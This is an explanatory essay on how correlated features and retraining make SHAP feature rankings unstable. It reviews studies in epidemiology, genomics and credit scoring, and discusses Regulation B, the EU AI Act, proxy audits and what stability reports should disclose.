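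The instability also affects the next step of the analysis. Lee tested whether past values of indicators helped predict spending, but only for the indicators that SHAP ranked highest. If a retrained model relied on a different indicator from the same cluster, the tests would cover that indicator and might omit the first. Corrections for multiple testing do not account for this, because they adjust only for the tests that the researcher ran.

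Not every set of features needs this treatment. In *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits*, the highest correlation among five broad traits was 0.34. SHAP rankings from 20 combinations of model and resampling method had a Kendall's W of 0.950, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. For a longer questionnaire, with correlations up to 0.75, W was 0.845. The lower agreement is consistent with the effect of multicollinearity, but the difference in the number of traits could also explain it.

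### What repeated runs reveal

In *Predictive association between control measures and chikungunya fever incidence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest 100 times with different seeds, using data from 143 villages and communities in one district of Foshan, China, during an outbreak of the mosquito-borne disease. The proportion of patients isolated in hospital ranked first in all 100 runs, and the density of construction sites ranked in the top three in 96. Green space and rooftop density reached the top three in only 41 and 45 runs. Someone who saw the results of a single run could easily have taken either for an established third factor.

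But the reruns measured permutation importance, not SHAP, and the two measures order the middle of the list differently. The density of vacant houses ranked third of eight by SHAP but seventh by permutation importance. The 100 runs therefore provide little evidence on whether SHAP's third place is stable.

The top result also shows that a stable ranking can be misleading. The researchers think hospital isolation ranked first because of reverse causation, in which severe local outbreaks changed how many patients were isolated. When they removed that feature, the share of variation the model explained fell from 21% to 5%, and population density rose from sixth place to second. Construction sites then ranked first in 98 of 100 runs, even though the model predicted very little.

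Unstable attributions are more costly in biomarker studies, because laboratories spend money on the genes or proteins at the top of the list. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* applied SHAP to neural networks trained on several kinds of molecular data. Some molecules with top SHAP scores in one run ranked below the median when the network started from different random weights. The paper also traced variation to the size of the network's layers and how it combined the data types. It did not attribute the changes to collinearity, although molecules in the same pathway often rise and fall together.

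The effects of changing a setting can be harder to notice, because the list of top genes can look stable at each value. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* compared models with high and low values of C, a setting that usually weakens the penalty on large coefficients as it increases. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 87 train-test splits when C was high and in only 2 when it was low. Six of the 12 genes characteristic of high-C models never reached the top 50 when C was low. Resampling the data at one value of C would not have revealed these differences.

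Combining many runs into one list can also discard redundant signals. *Exploring an Intermediate Colorectal Cancer Screening Test Based on Stool Proteomics* ran each of five algorithms with 50 seeds on 113 training samples and merged the top-25 lists by a Borda count, which awards points for position. The lists used each algorithm's own importance scores, not SHAP. Suppose first place earns 25 points and 25th place earns one. If two interchangeable proteins each come first in half the lists and are missing from the other half, they average 12.5 points each, and a protein that always comes 13th ranks above both with 13 points.

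Cickovic and Serafino used simulated data in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, because the correct feature ranking is rarely known in real studies. Each dataset had 50,000 rows and 50 features, and the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared the top ten with the true order in 500 runs. Agreement was close to perfect when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values.

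Cickovic and Serafino attribute the drop to correlations that average about 0.20, but that is the median over all pairs. Some pairs were much more strongly correlated and may have caused most of the drop. The test also measures recovery of the true weights, not agreement between retrained models, so a method could describe each trained model correctly and still score badly because the model's weights differed from the true ones. That matters to a bank that wants to know what drives defaults, but a bank that wants to know why its model refused someone only needs a correct description of the model. The views in the post are the writers' own and not the Bank's.

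### Reasons for refusing a loan

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications to test how retraining affects the reasons a lender gives. Salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity income had correlations of 0.7 with one another, and three other features were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and took the top reason for refusal from each model's explanation. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model produced it. Salary and bonus changed places most often.

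The 43.2% appears to count every applicant whose reason was not the same in all 25 models. If the reason is salary in 24 models and bonus in one, the applicant is counted, but two randomly chosen models would give different reasons only 8% of the time. The chance that one retraining changes an applicant's reason is therefore lower than 43.2%. The simulation also did not test uncorrelated income features, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement was due to correlation.

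A simple calculation suggests that correlation is only part of the reason two models explain the same decision differently. Two linear models have coefficients of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) on two standardised, normally distributed kinds of income. Among applicants below average on both, the models' top reasons differ for 13% if the two kinds of income are uncorrelated, 20% at a correlation of 0.7 and 64% at 0.99. The disagreement grows even though the coefficients stay the same, because correlated features put more applicants near a tie, where a small difference in coefficients is enough to reverse the order.

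Other tests by Caraker and colleagues found smaller effects. In a simulation with only income and debt-to-income ratio, 20% of reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. In the real Lending Club loans, no pairs of correlated features were unstable. The 43% is plausible for several similar income features, but it is not an estimate for lenders in general.

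Caraker and colleagues report that averaging the explanations of the 25 models made every applicant's top reason stable, but a single average always gives one answer per applicant. A proper test would compare averages from separate sets of 25 models. In real data on credit-card customers in Taiwan, which include six consecutive monthly bills, two neighbouring bills still swapped order of importance 16% of the time after averaging 25 models. A customer learns little from hearing that the fifth bill mattered more than the sixth.

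### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The official commentary says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender with a scoring system can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear model, this shortfall is the marginal SHAP value with its sign reversed, if all applicants serve as the background data. The lender can instead use the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, which is equivalent to changing the background data.

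The main reason given for a refusal can depend on whether the applicant is compared with all applicants or only with those near the pass mark, even if the model is not retrained. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 45 for payment history. If all applicants average 50 and 60, the shortfalls are 20 and 15, so income is the top reason. If applicants near the pass mark average 40 and 62, the shortfalls are 10 and 17, so payment history is the top reason.

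Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be accurate about the decision it made, whether or not another model would have given the same reasons. This conflicts with the recommendation by Caraker and colleagues that lenders take reasons from an average of many models, because an averaged explanation could cite a factor that the deployed model ignores. A safer approach is to explain the deployed model and, where it uses several closely related factors, list them together. The limit of about four reasons usually leaves room for that.

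The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 15 requires consistent performance in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not mention explanations. None of these articles requires the use of SHAP or explanations that stay the same after retraining.

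Under the 2024 text, most of these duties would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Organisations planning for compliance should check the date in the current consolidated text.

Caraker and colleagues argue that a provider may be in breach of the EU AI Act if its model has correlated features and it does not disclose the instability, though they say this is their own interpretation and not legal advice. They rely on Article 13(3)(b)(iii), which they miscite as point (ii). It requires providers to disclose foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation that misled someone about why they were refused a loan might qualify. Correlation alone seems too broad a reason to require disclosure, since their own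 Lending Club test found stable rankings despite correlated features. Their article-by-article guide also omits Article 86, the provision closest to their example of a refused borrower.

### Audits for proxies of protected traits

Auditors sometimes use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy, which is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected trait, as postcode can for race. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the proxy is collinear with an ordinary feature of nearly equal importance, an audit of one model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy. They conclude that the random seed decides the outcome, rather than how the model treats the protected trait.

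Two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same type of SHAP and the same background data will get the same answer, apart from sampling error, so the conclusion that an audit is a coin flip goes too far. It applies when each auditor examines a different retrained model, because those models do rely on the proxy to different degrees. An audit result therefore applies to one model and expires when the lender retrains it. Caraker and colleagues also calculate that an audit of three protected traits would be right about all three only 12.5% of the time, which assumes that the three results are independent coin flips.

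A low SHAP value for postcode can also mislead in a way that retraining doesn't reveal. If income carries the same information, a model can drop postcode and make almost the same decisions. Choosing the version that relies least on the proxy would improve the audit result without changing much for applicants. Conditional SHAP would not help, because it gives postcode credit in both versions.

Comparing outcomes avoids much of this difficulty. If the predictions of two models differ by δ in root mean square, the gap between the average scores of two groups can differ between the models by at most

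δ / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of people in one group. For the models with coefficients (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), δ is 0.14, so the limit for two groups of equal size is 0.28, compared with a standard deviation of 2.0 for the scores themselves. The importance ratio, by contrast, goes from 3:1 to 1:3. The limit applies to average scores, and refusal rates can shift more if many applicants are close to the cutoff. An outcome test also requires the auditor to know or estimate who belongs to each group, and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race outside exceptions such as home loans.

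### What a report should disclose

*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends grouping highly correlated features, reporting intervals for SHAP values from resampled data, and including the explanation settings in reporting checklists. Whether these steps are informative depends on how they are done. *Development of an Interpretable QSAR Model for Predicting Coagulation Factor XIIa Inhibitors* reports correlations among the top 20 features and compares SHAP rankings over 100 resamples of the chemical compounds. The description of the procedure mentions resampling the compounds but not refitting the model. If the model stayed fixed, the comparison shows only how the ranking varies with the compounds used to calculate it.

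A report should state how many models the researchers trained and which of the seeds, training rows and settings they changed between models. It should give the row- and column-sampling rates, because without sampling, a new seed may not change the model. For each correlated group, it should list the members, the rule that defined the group, and the group's total importance, calculated by adding the members' signed SHAP values before taking absolute values.

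Flip rates need to be reported with their definition and the number of models used to estimate them. With 20 models, an estimated flip rate of 25% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A pair that never flips in 25 models could still have a true flip rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

In their disclosure template, Caraker and colleagues call a ranking stable when a test statistic Z is above 1.96. Z is the average gap in importance divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of models, and a large Z shows only that the average order is reliable. They say the flip rate is at most about 2.5% above that threshold, but their own formula, Φ(−Z/√M), gives 35% for Z = 1.96 and M = 25 models. A report should give the flip rate itself. They also call the features in a group "interchangeable contributors", which is reasonable for prediction but could mislead a reader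 who wants to know which feature causes the outcome.

The type of SHAP needs the same precision: marginal, conditional or path-dependent, the source and number of background rows, the units of the output and the version of the software. For an invented tumour model, the whole disclosure could be this short:

"We grouped radius, perimeter and area, whose pairwise correlations are all above 0.95. We trained 50 models, each with a new seed and a new resample of the rows. The group ranked first in all 50. Within it, perimeter ranked above area in 27 models and below it in 23, so we do not order them. We computed marginal SHAP values in log-odds, using 500 background rows from the training data. The values for individual patients describe only the deployed model."
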